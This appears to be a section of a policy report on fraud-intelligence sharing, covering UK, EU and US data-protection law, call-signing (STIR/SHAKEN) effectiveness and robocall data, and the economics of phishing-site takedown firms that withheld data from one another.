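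Data protection law makes much the same distinction, which is why companies share web addresses so freely. The distinction is imperfect, because scammers discard phone numbers and a phone company may later give one to a new customer, who inherits the number's reputation.

Warning about an account is also very different from warning about its holder. Fraudulent money did arrive in Ms A's account, so a warning about the account number would have been correct. The marker was wrong because it accused her. *Sharing Fraud Intelligence Under the Payment Services Regulation* (Arnal, 2026) describes France's national scheme, run by its central bank, which lets payment firms share the identifiers of suspect accounts and details of the fraud but not the holders' identities. Such a warning stops payments to the account but does not follow the holder to another bank. The weakness is that a real mule can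 open a new account elsewhere with a clean record, which is the problem Cifas markers address.

### What the law allows in Britain and the EU

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version, a company needs a lawful basis to use personal data. For fraud, it usually relies on legitimate interests. To do so, it must have a legitimate purpose, need the data to achieve that purpose because nothing less intrusive would work, and have an interest that outweighs the effect on the people concerned. The law names fraud prevention as a legitimate purpose, so the argument is usually about the other two requirements.

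In *Sharing personal information when preventing, detecting and investigating scams and frauds*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office gives the example of a phone company or platform that believes a consumer has probably been exposed to a scam and tells the consumer's bank, so that the bank can add checks to payments. The company can justify this by the need to prevent imminent harm, provided that it shares no more than the bank needs.

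In that example the data concern a likely victim. Data about a suspect are harder to share, because the law treats even an allegation of crime as criminal offence data. Suppose Harbour Bank, the invented bank from earlier sections, wants to tell a platform which account was used to defraud a customer. The bank needs a lawful basis and must meet a specific condition in the Data Protection Act 2018, such as preventing unlawful acts. It must also have a policy document that sets out its procedures and its rules for deleting the data. The platform needs its own lawful basis, condition and policy document.

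Britain has since made the first step easier. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a separate basis called recognised legitimate interest, which took effect on 5 February 2026 (Mayer Brown, *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest*, 2026). It covers preventing, detecting and investigating crime, including scams. A company that relies on it no longer has to weigh its interest against the individual's, according to A&O Shearman's *New and updated UK guidance on recognised legitimate interest*, but companies can still use the old basis instead.

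Privacy advocates have reason to dislike this, because the balancing question is what makes a company think about somebody like Ms A. The other limits remain. The ICO's *Crime condition* says that the use of data must be "more than just useful", targeted and proportionate. Companies must still keep the data accurate, so a false marker is as unlawful as before.

The EU's Payment Services Regulation goes further by making some sharing compulsory. Arnal explains that Article 83(a) requires banks and other payment firms to join sharing arrangements and exchange data when they have objectively justified reasons to suspect a customer of fraud and need the data to monitor transactions. They may share the suspected behaviour, the account or payment concerned, and the reasons for suspicion, but not how a payer normally uses their security credentials, which can include habits such as typing rhythm.

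Arnal thinks that the fixed list of data gives banks legal certainty but will become outdated as fraud changes. She also considers the rules for platforms and phone companies circular, because they permit an exchange only after there is suspicion, yet a company often needs the other party's information to suspect anything. EuroDaT, a European data-sharing service, lets banks compare information in a secure environment before they have a firm suspicion. Fraud teams would find that useful, but it is close to what the EDPB objected to, because the banks would be examining customers who have done nothing suspicious.

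### What the law allows in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend on who holds the record. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act limits what banks may tell outsiders about their customers, with an exception for preventing fraud. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects banks from lawsuits when they share information with one another. To qualify, a bank must register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, confirm that the other bank has registered, and keep the information secure. The section concerns money laundering and terrorist financing, but FinCEN stated in 2020 that it also covers suspected fraud that produces money to launder.

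Section 314(b) lets a bank use what it learns to decide whether to open or keep an account, without having to tell the customer. Its protection covers only financial institutions. Phone companies and platforms cannot register, so a bank that warns a platform has to rely on the ordinary fraud exception.

Section 222 of the Communications Act lets a phone company disclose customer information to protect users from fraudulent use of its service. That plausibly covers a warning about a customer who makes scam calls. It less clearly covers telling a bank whether an honest customer is on the phone, as in Britain's Scam Signal. A US version would be safer with the customer's consent.

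### A legal bar or legal caution

The ICO says in *Data protection is not an excuse when tackling scams and fraud* (2024) that companies' reluctance to share data can cause serious emotional and financial harm. The evidence in Britain mostly supports the regulator. Cifas members have shared the names of suspected fraudsters for years, and Stop Scams UK's members send platforms details of mule accounts. If the law forbade this kind of sharing, the ICO would presumably have intervened by now.

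Firms' caution about sharing is still understandable. The ICO promises to consider good-faith efforts when deciding on enforcement, but it cannot stop a customer from suing. Macfarlanes' *Data protection is not an excuse* lists the guidance among several British measures that encourage sharing. One of them, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, protects banks and some other regulated businesses from claims for breach of confidence when they share information to fight economic crime. The Act leaves data protection law in place and does not cover ordinary phone companies or platforms. Each sharing agreement also requires legal work, which a large bank can afford more easily than a small payment firm.

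In some places the law does bar sharing. The GDPR lets private companies handle data about suspected crimes only where EU or national law authorises it, so sharing that is routine in one member country may be unlawful in another. Call records and the content of private messages have extra protection in both Europe and the United States. Section 314(b) doesn't protect phone companies or platforms from liability, which doesn't make sharing illegal but gives careful lawyers reason to hesitate.

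The British and EU regulators disagree less than their statements suggest. The ICO is mostly encouraging companies to share specific information about a suspected scam, while the EDPB was objecting to banks pooling information about customers in general.

### Expiry, appeal and records

The damage a wrong flag does depends on the safeguards, and some are much stronger than others. Cifas markers last up to six years. The EU regulation sets a maximum of five years from the suspected payment and requires firms to delete the data earlier if they no longer need it. A single limit for all data is crude, because a scam website may be gone in days and a warning about an account number has little use after the bank closes the account.

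People can't appeal a flag they don't know exists. To check for a Cifas marker, a person has to send a formal request with two forms of identification. They can then complain to the company that placed it, then to Cifas, then to the ombudsman. Lipson found that a successful complaint about a closed account very rarely reopens it. US law gives people better notice when a bank rejects them based on a report from a consumer reporting agency such as ChexSystems. The bank must tell them which agency supplied the report, and they can dispute it.

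A recent British rule lengthened the notice a bank must give before closing an account to 90 days and requires the bank to explain why. It applies to contracts that began on or after 28 April 2026. But HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) lists an exception where there are reasonable grounds to suspect serious crime. An early draft required reasonable belief, a higher standard, but the Treasury lowered it after the industry objected. The new right is therefore weakest for people whom a bank wrongly suspects of fraud. Banks have a point about notice, because a warning gives a real money mule time to empty the account, and British law can make it an offence to reveal that a bank has reported a customer. Freezing the account and explaining promptly afterwards would stop a mule from emptying it and partly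 address the legal problem.

The EU regulation instead bars a payment firm from ending a relationship, or holding a flag against a future applicant, solely because of another firm's information that it has not assessed itself. How much this helps will depend on what counts as an assessment, since a clerk could arguably meet the requirement by glancing at a flag and agreeing with it.

Good records make such reviews possible. If every flag includes its origin, date and evidence, a bank can tell whether two flags are separate observations or one is a copy of the other. If the system also logs who read the flag, a correction can reach all of them, which would have spared Ms A from explaining herself to each company. Arnal warns that national schemes may adopt different thresholds for issuing alerts and different rules for withdrawing them. A mark that means "under review" in one country could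 then lead to a refusal in another.

Companies can also require stronger proof when an error would do more harm. US phone companies may block calls based on statistical analysis, but the FCC forbids them to block a 911 call unless they know without a doubt that it is unlawful. By the same reasoning, an 8% chance that an account belongs to a money mule might justify a short delay and a phone call, but a bank should need far stronger evidence before it labels someone a fraudster for six years.

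### Matching without showing the list

Encryption can reduce what companies reveal while they compare notes. Suppose that Harbour Bank wants to know whether any of its customers' payees are on a foreign bank's list of suspected mule accounts, and neither bank wants to hand over its list. One well-known method, private set intersection, works as follows:

1. Each bank converts its account numbers into large numbers and scrambles them with a secret key.
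2. The banks exchange the scrambled lists, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own key.
3. They compare the results. An account on both lists produces the same value whichever bank scrambled it first, because raising a number to the power *a* and then *b* gives the same answer as *b* and then *a*.

The banks learn which accounts match but cannot read the others. If the system scrambled account numbers with a public formula instead of secret keys, a bank could run every possible number through the formula and look for matches, because account numbers are short. Even with keys, a dishonest participant could submit thousands of guesses, so the system still needs to limit and log queries. Cryptographers have proposed a related scheme, the Phish Market protocol, for companies that trade lists of phishing sites.

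Swift, the bank-owned network that carries payment messages around the world, worked with 13 banks, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, to test technology that lets banks detect fraud together without sharing their records. Swift (2025) reports that in the first experiment, the banks checked intelligence on suspicious accounts across borders without exposing the underlying data. The second added federated learning, in which each bank trains a fraud-detection model on its own records and shares only what the model has learned. In a test on ten million artificial transactions, the joint model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data.

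This is encouraging for the privacy view because it suggests that banks can learn from one another without building a common file on their customers. But the test used artificial transactions with fraud designed into them, and real fraudsters change their methods when a model starts to catch them. Swift planned a second phase with real data and more banks. Its announcement gave no figure for honest payments flagged, which matters most to customers. In the country with 10 million accounts, a test that caught 90% of mules instead of 45%, while still flagging 1% of honest accounts, would raise the share of mules among flagged accounts from about 4% to about 8%. Encryption would hide the other 92%, which are honest accounts, from companies that had no match for them, but it cannot help a bank recognise a mistaken match.

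## Has verification reduced spoofing and scam calls?

More than five years have passed since the main US deadline for signing calls, in June 2021. More calls now arrive signed, but many signatures carry the wrong grade, and Americans received more robocalls in 2025 than in any year since 2019. Britain, Singapore and the large email providers took other approaches and have had somewhat better results against the kind of impersonation they targeted. However, fraudsters seem to have moved to numbers, apps and domains that the measures do not cover.

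Nobody can count spoofed calls directly because phone companies can't recognise all of them, so researchers use indirect measures. One is the signed share, the percentage of calls that still have a signature when they reach the recipient's phone company. Another is how many calls with a known false number got an A grade anyway. Counts of robocalls, complaints and reported losses are closer to what people care about, but they include calls from genuine numbers, and some robocalls are requested, such as school closure notices.

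### How many calls arrive signed

Most of the figures on signing come from TNS and TransNexus, which both sell anti-robocall services to phone companies. According to TNS (2026), 85% of the traffic between seven of the largest US carriers was signed in 2025, and 93% of those signed calls had an A-level attestation. Between smaller carriers, only 17.5% of the traffic was signed. TNS blames the smaller carriers' old equipment, in an announcement that also advertises a TNS service for replacing it. The explanation is probably still right, because a signature cannot cross an old-style link. TNS (2024) also gave 85% for the large carriers in 2023, so the figures show no progress since then.

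TransNexus instead measures the calls that its customers, hundreds of phone companies, receive from other companies. The table uses its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) and the editions for April, July and August.

| Month in 2026 | Calls that arrived signed | Calls that arrived with an A | Share of A grades among calls signed by the "top ten" robocall signers |
|---|---|---|---|
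| February | 44.5% | 28.4% | 83.7% |
| April | 42.3% | 27.6% | 63.8% |
| July | 54.3% | 33.7% | 98.6% |
| August | 54.8% | 33.8% | 71% |

The August figure is the highest in more than five years of monthly counts. Before that, the signed share had been falling. TransNexus told the FCC that it fell from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, and attributed at least part of the fall to calls travelling over older links. The number of companies authorised to sign kept growing while the share fell, so getting more companies to sign does not help much if other companies then lose the signatures.

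The signed share rose by 5.5 percentage points in July alone, and TransNexus gives no reason. The jump could reflect a large carrier changing its routes or a change in whose calls TransNexus' customers received. More than 45% of the calls still arrive without a signature for the recipient's phone company to check.

### What an A is worth

TransNexus ranks the "top ten" companies in the table by the percentage of their signed calls that it identifies as robocalls, not by the number of robocalls they sign. A small company with little traffic can therefore make the list, and the names can change every month. That probably explains why the share of A grades rose from 63.8% in April to 98.6% in July, then fell to 71% in August. In all four months, however, the companies with the highest percentages of robocalls gave most of their calls an A, so a signature does not show that a caller is honest.

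The grades still tell phone companies something. In August, TransNexus identified 1.6% of the calls with an A as robocalls, against 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. Out of 1,000 calls that its customers received, that works out as follows:

- 338 calls had an A, and about 5 of them were robocalls.
- 57 had a B, and about 2 were robocalls.
- 80 had a C, and about 6 were robocalls.

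A call with a C was therefore almost five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A. But calls with an A are so common that they include roughly two in five of the graded robocalls. A phone company that blocked every call with a C would stop 6 robocalls and 74 other calls.

An A means that the caller has the right to use the number, so a robocaller that owns its number can correctly receive one. Calls with numbers known to be false are a better test of the grades, and the FCC cites two sets of them. In one, the American Bankers Association analysed 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. The combined figure may make the grading look worse than it is, because a B does not certify the caller's right to the number.

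TNS ran a cleaner test, using calls from the first half of 2025 that showed invalid numbers. No caller can have the right to use such a number, so every A attestation on these calls was wrong. Certain large carriers gave an A to about 8% of their invalid-number calls, while the other carriers gave one to 57% of theirs. Lingo's mistake in New Hampshire was therefore fairly typical of a smaller company.

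Scammers can also get an A grade that is technically correct. They can call through a SIM box, a device that holds many SIM cards, so that the mobile network treats the calls as coming from its own subscribers. TNS describes this as a way around the checks. However, the number on the screen may well belong to the SIM card, in which case the A is accurate even though the call is a scam.

### Robocalls, complaints and losses

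US robocalls averaged 2.56 billion a month in 2025, or about 7.5 per person, according to figures from the consumer group US PIRG that Altwlkany and colleagues cite. The monthly average had risen for three years in a row. The same paper gives a figure of 4.1 billion for December 2025, but that probably includes wanted calls that the yearly average leaves out, so it isn't good evidence of a sudden surge.

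Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about unwanted calls also rose, from about 2.1 million in 2024 to more than 2.6 million in 2025. The share about robocalls grew from 52.7% to 61.2%, so robocall complaints increased by over 40%, from roughly 1.1 million to 1.6 million. The true increase may be larger, because the FTC stopped recording complaints during the government shutdown in October 2025. Reported losses to phone fraud rose from $948 million in 2024 to $1.1 billion in 2025.

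FCC complaint data look better. The agency received 906,622 informal robocall complaints from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. But the period ends before the rise in 2025, and people may have given up complaining to the FCC.

Complaint data depend on who chooses to complain. Academic researchers avoid this problem by using a honeypot, a set of unused phone numbers to which almost any call is unsolicited. *Who's Calling?* (2020), by Sathvik Prasad, Bradley Reaves and colleagues at North Carolina State University, reports on a honeypot of up to 66,606 US lines that ran for 11 months. The researchers answered some of the calls automatically and grouped the recordings into campaigns. Most campaigns rarely used the same number twice, so a blocklist would have done little to stop them. This was a good argument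 for call signing, and the researchers were hopeful about it at the time.

*Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, a later study by Prasad, Aleksandr Nahapetyan and Reaves, compared data from honeypots run by universities and companies with consumer complaints and enforcement records. Some of the data covered more than five years, and the study also compared the audio and transcripts of about 3 million calls. It found that unsolicited calls were slowly declining, although volumes remained high, and that robocallers had adapted to call signing. These results are more mixed than people who cite the study tend to suggest. The decline is fairly credible because independent sources agree on it, but the study came out before the increase in 2025.

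Altwlkany and colleagues at the communications company Infobip published a much broader honeypot study in 2026. They monitored more than 100,000 numbers in 65 countries for nine months and collected 8.7 million call records, as well as 677 recordings and 839 transcripts from 28 campaigns. They found robocalls around the world, but the problem was far more severe in the United States than anywhere else.

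The paper also states flatly that call signing has "not been effective". It bases this on work by Prasad's group, which found that the system cannot fully authenticate calls from abroad or calls that cross an old circuit. The new honeypot could not have tested the claim, because it ran for nine months, long after the US deadline, and has no earlier period for comparison. Congress made signing compulsory because the robocall problem was already so bad, so the fact that the US has the most robocalls does not show that signing failed.

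### Success at what?

The FCC's first report to Congress on the system, in 2022, concluded that it was effective at authenticating caller ID information, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. By this standard, the system works if it correctly shows which company vouched for a number, and it isn't to blame when scammers call from their own numbers. The engineers who designed it would probably agree. But this is an awkward defence for a regulator, because the public was promised fewer scam calls, and because a purely technical test passes a system in which more than half of some carriers' invalid numbers receive an A-level attestation.

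The FCC (2025) has since widened the question, asking in the notice that opened its second review about the system "as a tool to combat illegal robocalls". Four years after the deadline, it had still not settled what standard to use to judge effectiveness, and it asked for views on that too (Mintz, *Telephone and Texting Compliance News*, 2025). Two associations of smaller carriers, INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), urged the FCC to look at the system's real-world effect as well as the technology. They also suggested requiring phone companies and the firms that analyse calls for them to report performance data. In TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, a summary of the responses, eight filers blamed old network links and five complained about undeserved A grades.

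The resulting report came out in December 2025. Later FCC proposals cite it as acknowledging that call-blocking and labeling software makes mistakes when phone companies sign calls incorrectly. *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026) similarly says that uneven compliance undermines trust in verified calls.

Robocalls rose in 2025, so call signing was not enough to bring them down, but they might have risen faster without it. Calls are cheap to make, callers usually pay nothing for the ones nobody answers, and software has made artificial voices easy to produce. None of the figures above shows how many robocalls Americans would have received without signing, so the rise doesn't mean that signing had no effect.

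The FCC's staggered deadlines offer a way to test whether signing calls deters spoofing. Large companies had to sign by June 2021, small ones without their own network equipment by June 2022, and small ones with it by June 2023. A researcher could compare how many spoofed calls investigators traced to each group before and after its deadline. If signing deters spoofing, each group's number should have dropped at a different time. The comparison would need regular data on which companies the tracebacks led to, but the FCC stopped publishing its quarterly traceback reports after 2024, according to Commsrisk's *Top US Expert Slams FCC for ‘Intentionally’ Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*. An annual report still goes to Congress, but Commsrisk found its 88 pages of tables close to unreadable.

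### Spoofed numbers or rented ones

The Commsrisk article presents the work of Tom Walker, who led fraud investigations for AT&T and T-Mobile for 20 years. He thinks the FCC has been fighting the wrong problem. In his view, spoofing was the main cause of complaints about unwanted calls only from about 2017 to 2019, and it has probably never been the main cause of financial losses. He found no FCC study of what percentage of illegal robocalls are spoofed.

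Walker therefore examined 1.77 million complaints that people made to the FTC between October 2024 and July 2025. He reasoned that if callers displayed random false numbers, each phone company's share of the complaints would roughly match its share of all numbers. Instead, 74% of the complaints were about numbers belonging to 23 companies, which hold about 19% of the assigned number ranges and mainly sell internet-based numbers to callers and resellers. A number from one of these companies was roughly 12 times as likely to attract a complaint as a number from any other company. Walker concludes that the callers had rented the numbers, and that careless sales of numbers matter more than spoofing.

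This is good evidence against random spoofing, although a spoofer could deliberately imitate numbers from those ranges. The complaints also cover lawful but annoying telemarketers, who buy numbers from the same companies. Commsrisk reports that Demurrage, an activist group that investigates phone fraud, independently reached the same view of rented numbers.

Walker's finding is also weaker evidence against call signing than Commsrisk suggests. If signing had made spoofing harder, scammers would have switched to rented numbers, and the complaints would look the same as they do now. Walker's dates count against this explanation, since he puts the end of the spoofing wave before the 2021 deadline. But nobody has the earlier breakdown needed to settle the question, and scammers may have switched for more than one reason.

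### What the FCC proposed in May 2026

The FCC blames the poor results mainly on phone companies that ignore the rules or help scammers. Few companies seem to do this. ZipDX, whose head, David Frankel, often writes to the FCC about illegal calls, found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the problem calls it analysed and 45 carriers for 90%. For comparison, the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database listed 10,872 companies in April 2026. ZipDX chose which calls to analyse, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country, but if they are even roughly right, cutting off a few dozen companies could prevent many problem calls.

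A phone company must currently take reasonable steps to ensure that its suppliers, the companies that send it calls, are not passing on a high volume of illegal traffic. The FCC proposes to drop the high-volume condition and specify the checks. A phone company would have to collect each supplier's legal name, real business address, bank details, and the names of everyone who owns 10% or more of it. It would also have to speak to one of the people in charge and compare the supplier's details with those of other suppliers, which might expose a banned company that has returned under a new name. It would then have to keep monitoring the supplier's calls and act on what it finds.

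The FCC also wants to write the A, B and C grades into its rules. A phone company could not give an A or a B without first completing the required checks on its customer. At present, a caller may buy service from a reseller, which buys from a larger company, which then signs the calls without knowing who the caller is. Under the proposal, the reseller would choose the grade because it deals with the caller directly, and the larger company would sign the calls with that grade. The FCC itself points out that a dishonest reseller could then choose its own grades.

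Finally, phone companies would have to block unsigned internet calls that show a North American number, except for emergency calls. Gateway providers could pass on unsigned calls from abroad but would have to sign them. Calls that arrive over older links would still go through, and the next company with an internet connection would sign them with a C.

Frankel's figures suggest that blocking unsigned calls under this rule could catch at most about a third of traced calls, because the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. Some of the unsigned calls had presumably lost their signatures on old links, where the rule would not apply. Dishonest companies could also move to old links. The FCC has proposed banning this, but to enforce the ban it would have to prove that a company chose the route to lose the signature and not because it was cheap.

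Under the proposed fines, the starting penalty would be $2,500 for each illegal call that got through because a company had not checked its supplier, and $1,000 for each call with an undeserved grade. The starting penalty for Lingo's 3,978 calls with an A would have been nearly $4 million, about twice the fine the FCC proposed for Lingo.

The rules would take effect at least 12 months after the FCC publishes a final version, so they cannot have influenced the figures in this section. They would do more about spoofing than about rented numbers, which the FCC covers in a separate April 2026 proposal on customer checks. Both depend on enforcement, which has been poor. According to Walker, 49 phone companies each received more than five traceback requests between April 2023 and December 2024 and failed to answer at least 85% of them. The FCC took two years on average to remove 31 of these companies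 from its database, and the other 18 were still in good standing when he wrote. One company, Chase Tech, had filed a medical article about hysterectomies as its plan for preventing robocalls.

Officials have continued to press for a better database, and in November 2026, 49 attorneys general sent the FCC suggestions for strengthening it (Law360, *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*). The same month, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecoms from direct access to US phone numbers, citing both scam calls and espionage (Phillips 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Commsrisk had earlier complained that the FCC was threatening China's three largest phone companies over inadequate plans while overlooking hundreds of other bad plans in the same database. The espionage concern may justify the vote, but it also makes the vote a poor guide to how the FCC will treat careless American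 companies.

### Britain's one-year promise

Britain tackled spoofing by blocking calls from abroad that show British landline numbers instead of signing calls, and there is some evidence that this works. When Ofcom first backed this blocking in 2022, it cited TalkTalk, a phone company which had seen complaints about scam calls fall by 65% after it started blocking. That is a bigger drop than any reported for call signing, but it comes from one company's complaint figures, and the scammers may have switched to calling customers of companies that had not started blocking.

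After blocking became general in January 2025, scammers switched to the British mobile numbers that the rule exempted. This is the clearest case of displacement in any of these countries, because the phone companies saw it happen. Blocking was still useful, because scammers could no longer show a bank's landline number from abroad, and a call from an unknown mobile is less convincing.

In November 2025 Britain's largest mobile networks promised to stop foreign call centres from spoofing British numbers within a year. The promise was part of the Telecoms Charter, a voluntary agreement with the government. They probably missed that target. Ofcom's rule on mobile numbers does not apply until July 2027, and even then it will only hide unverified numbers. Some networks may have acted earlier, but they had no reliable way to tell all the spoofed calls from the genuine ones, so they are very unlikely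 to have ended spoofing in time.

### Text names in Singapore

Singapore's registry of text-message sender names seems to have worked well against the problem it was meant to solve. The government reported that text-message scams fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, when the registry was new and still voluntary. The starting point makes the drop look larger, because the wave of fake OCBC messages was building at the end of 2021. Banks also stopped putting links in their texts in early 2022, which would have reduced scams even without the registry. Still, the registry made the trick behind the OCBC scam much harder to repeat.

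Singapore's police nevertheless recorded a rise in total scam losses, from about S$630 million in 2021 to S$1.1 billion in 2024. Much of the fraud now reaches victims through messaging apps and social media, which the registry does not cover. Some of the increase in losses would have happened anyway, since investment and job scams never depended on using a bank's name. Altwlkany and colleagues mention a similar pattern in the Philippines, where text scams reportedly fell in 2025 while scam calls rose by 78% in the third quarter.

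### Email after the bulk-sender rules

Google has published the most impressive figure for any of these measures, and no regulator has come close to a similar change in a single year. Google said that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, the year its rules for bulk senders took effect, a drop of 265 billion messages.

The figure measures how many senders followed the rules, though, not how much fraud the rules prevented. When a shop set up SPF or DKIM for the first time, its newsletters became authenticated, but this did not protect anyone from phishing. Mail from a lookalike domain with correct records also counts as an improvement. Google said that users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, but it had also introduced new AI models to detect phishing, so the rules account for only part of the drop.

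US complaints show little sign of a wider fall in email fraud. The FBI received about 190,000 complaints of phishing and spoofing in each of 2024 and 2025. In the FTC's figures for 2025, people still said that fraudsters had first contacted them by email and text message more often than by phone call. The FBI's category covers calls and texts as well as email, so its total could hide a drop in spoofed email if fraudsters had switched to calls and texts.

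## Why firms hold back data and tolerate abuse that harms others

Some companies that could reduce scams have little financial reason to try. A company that blocks a fraudster pays for the work, but much of the benefit goes to other companies' customers. Moore, Clayton and Anderson write in *The Economics of Online Crime* that the economic study of computer security took off in 2001 with the observation that poor incentives explain security failures at least as often as technical faults do.

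### Two banks and one control

Suppose that Harbour Bank and a rival, Quay Bank, can each buy a control that spots mule accounts. Each control costs its buyer £6 million and saves each bank £4 million, because mules receive money from both banks' customers. Both banks refund victims, so each bears its own customers' losses. The table shows each bank's overall gain or loss in millions of pounds.

| | Quay Bank invests | Quay Bank does not invest |
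|---|---|---|
| **Harbour Bank invests** | 2 each | Harbour −2, Quay 4 |
| **Harbour Bank does not invest** | Harbour 4, Quay −2 | 0 each |

If Quay invests, Harbour gets 2 by investing too and 4 by holding back. If Quay does not invest, Harbour loses 2 by investing and gets 0 by holding back. Whatever Quay does, Harbour does better by holding back, and the same is true of Quay. Both therefore hold back and get 0, although each would get 2 if both invested.

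Suppose each bank agrees to pay the other 3 if it benefits from the other's control. A bank that invests alone now gets 1 instead of −2, and the bank that holds back gets 1 instead of 4. If both invest, the payments cancel out and each keeps 2. Each bank is now better off investing whatever the other does, because it gets 2 rather than 1 if the other invests and 1 rather than 0 if the other doesn't.

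A fine of 3 for not investing has the same effect. A bank that doesn't invest then gets 1 if the other bank invests and −3 if neither does, compared with 2 and −2 for investing. Any payment or fine above 2 would be enough, because the control costs the buyer 2 more than it saves the buyer.

The payment requires somebody to measure how much one bank's control helped the other, while the fine requires a regulator to know who invested. Britain's rule that the receiving bank pays half of each refund partly avoids both problems, because a bank that lets in money mules automatically bears part of the loss. Voluntary payments also get harder to arrange as the number of banks grows. Quay has a good reason to agree when there are only two banks, because otherwise Harbour won't invest, but if there are fifty, each can hope that the other 49 will pay.

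Incentives differ when a protection works only if everyone joins, because no firm can free ride on the others. For example, a call signature reaches the recipient's phone company only if every company on the route can pass it on. Suppose two phone companies share a route. The equipment costs each company 6 to install, and it saves each of them 8 if both install it and nothing otherwise. If both install it, each gains 2. If only one does, it loses 6 and the other gains nothing.

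Each company in this case should join if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to join, since three-quarters of 8 is 6. This condition is harder to meet on a long route. If nine other companies must join and each is independently 95% likely to do so, the chance that all nine will is only 63%. A firm common deadline could solve this problem without permanent payments. The economist Hal Varian drew the same distinction between protection that depends on everyone's combined effort and protection that is only as strong as its weakest participant.

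### Two takedown companies that would not share

The best historical measurement of the harm caused by withholding data comes from the removal of phishing websites. Banks often hire takedown companies to find fake copies of their websites and get them removed. Two such companies gave their lists of phishing sites to Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, then at Cambridge University, but did not share them with each other.

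Takedown companies reckoned that they removed phishing sites within hours, but Moore and Clayton measured an average of days. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, explains the difference. If company A finds a site that imitates a bank whose contract is with company B, A does nothing because nobody is paying it to act, and B does nothing because it doesn't know about the site.

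In *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2008) combined six months of lists from several sources, including the two companies, and monitored every site until it disappeared. Up to 40% of the sites imitating the companies' client banks were known to someone else but never to the company the bank had hired. That company learned of another 29% only after others had found them. A site stayed online about five days longer if the company never learned of it, and about two days longer if it learned late.

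*Co-operating to tackle “phishing”* (Clayton, 2008), a set of conference slides, gives figures for one heavily attacked bank. Of the 2,368 phishing sites that targeted the bank, its takedown company never learned of 1,215, slightly more than half.

| Who found the site | Sites | Average hours online | Median hours online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bank's takedown company | 361 | 21 | 0 |
| The takedown company, then others | 48 | 92 | 7 |
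| Others, then the takedown company | 744 | 69 | 22 |
| Only others | 1,215 | 254 | 40 |

The averages are much higher than the medians because a few sites survived for weeks. A median of 0 means that at least half of the sites were already gone when the researchers first checked. The pattern is the same in data from a company whose brand fraudsters were copying. Fake sites on free web hosts lasted 4.3 hours on average if the company knew about them and 114.7 hours if it did not.

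Missed sites may have lasted longer partly because they were different, for example because they used hosts that respond slowly to everyone. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since takedown companies get sites removed by contacting hosts, and they cannot do that for sites they do not know about. The researchers did not know why anyone removed the missed sites at all, but their best guess was that people had complained directly to internet providers.

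Moore and Clayton estimated that the failure to share put an extra $326 million a year at risk. They based this on how many more hours the sites stayed up and how many more people would have entered their passwords in that time. Actual losses were probably smaller, because a bank's own controls can stop a thief who has a password. The estimate covers only two companies, although others were in the same business.

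Clayton's slides show that the benefits of sharing would have been very uneven:

| Six-month total | Company A's client banks | Company B's client banks |
|---|---|---|
| Money at risk | $276 million | $32 million |
| Money at risk if companies had shared | $113 million | $28.5 million |
| Difference | $163 million | $3.5 million |

Sharing would have cut the money at risk by 59% for A's clients and 11% for B's. The published $326 million is exactly twice A's six-month figure, so it seems to leave out B. B's list was more complete, or at least closer to the researchers' own, and its clients were smaller banks that fraudsters attacked less often. A straight swap would have given B little in return for its work, so its refusal made commercial sense. A could also have achieved some of its clients' gain without B, because the researchers' sources included PhishTank, a free list open to the public.

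### The industry's reply

Moore and Clayton recommended that takedown companies share their lists, as antivirus companies have shared samples of suspect code since the early 1990s. They hoped the banks would insist on it, since the banks would gain most and were paying for the service.

Eric Olson, a vice president of the takedown company Cyveillance, replied in a comment on the blog that the proposal would have the opposite effect. He wrote that finding phishing sites quickly takes technology, staff and expertise. He argued that if the strongest companies had to give their results to weaker competitors, they would move their money and people to other products, leaving banks with the least competent suppliers. He also rejected the comparison with antivirus companies.

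Olson is right that antivirus software is a poor comparison. The same virus can infect the customers of any antivirus company, so a new sample is useful to all of them, while a phishing site matters mainly to the company hired by the bank it imitates. He also describes the same problem as the two-bank example, since a company that finds sites for everyone pays the full cost and gets only part of the benefit. But he had no figures to show that sharing would drive companies out of business, and his own company sold the service. Takedown companies mostly preferred that banks hire several of them to fill the gaps, which would have protected customers but required banks to pay the industry more.

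Economists had already studied the same problem in other areas of security. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn warned in 2003 that companies might take shared security information without contributing any or paying for their own protection. Others found that sharing could also benefit the companies that took part. Moore thought this research made a collapse of the industry unlikely, but he accepted the point about incentives. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *How can we co-operate to tackle phishing*, he proposed a club in which companies that receive more information than they give pay the others.

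In his example, 500 sites imitate a client of company A. A finds 400 of them and company B finds the other 100. Another 500 sites imitate a client of B. B finds 300 of these and A finds the other 200. A has given B 200 useful addresses and received 100, so B pays A a finder's fee for the difference of 100. The fee has the same purpose as the payment of 3 between the banks, because it rewards the company that found more.

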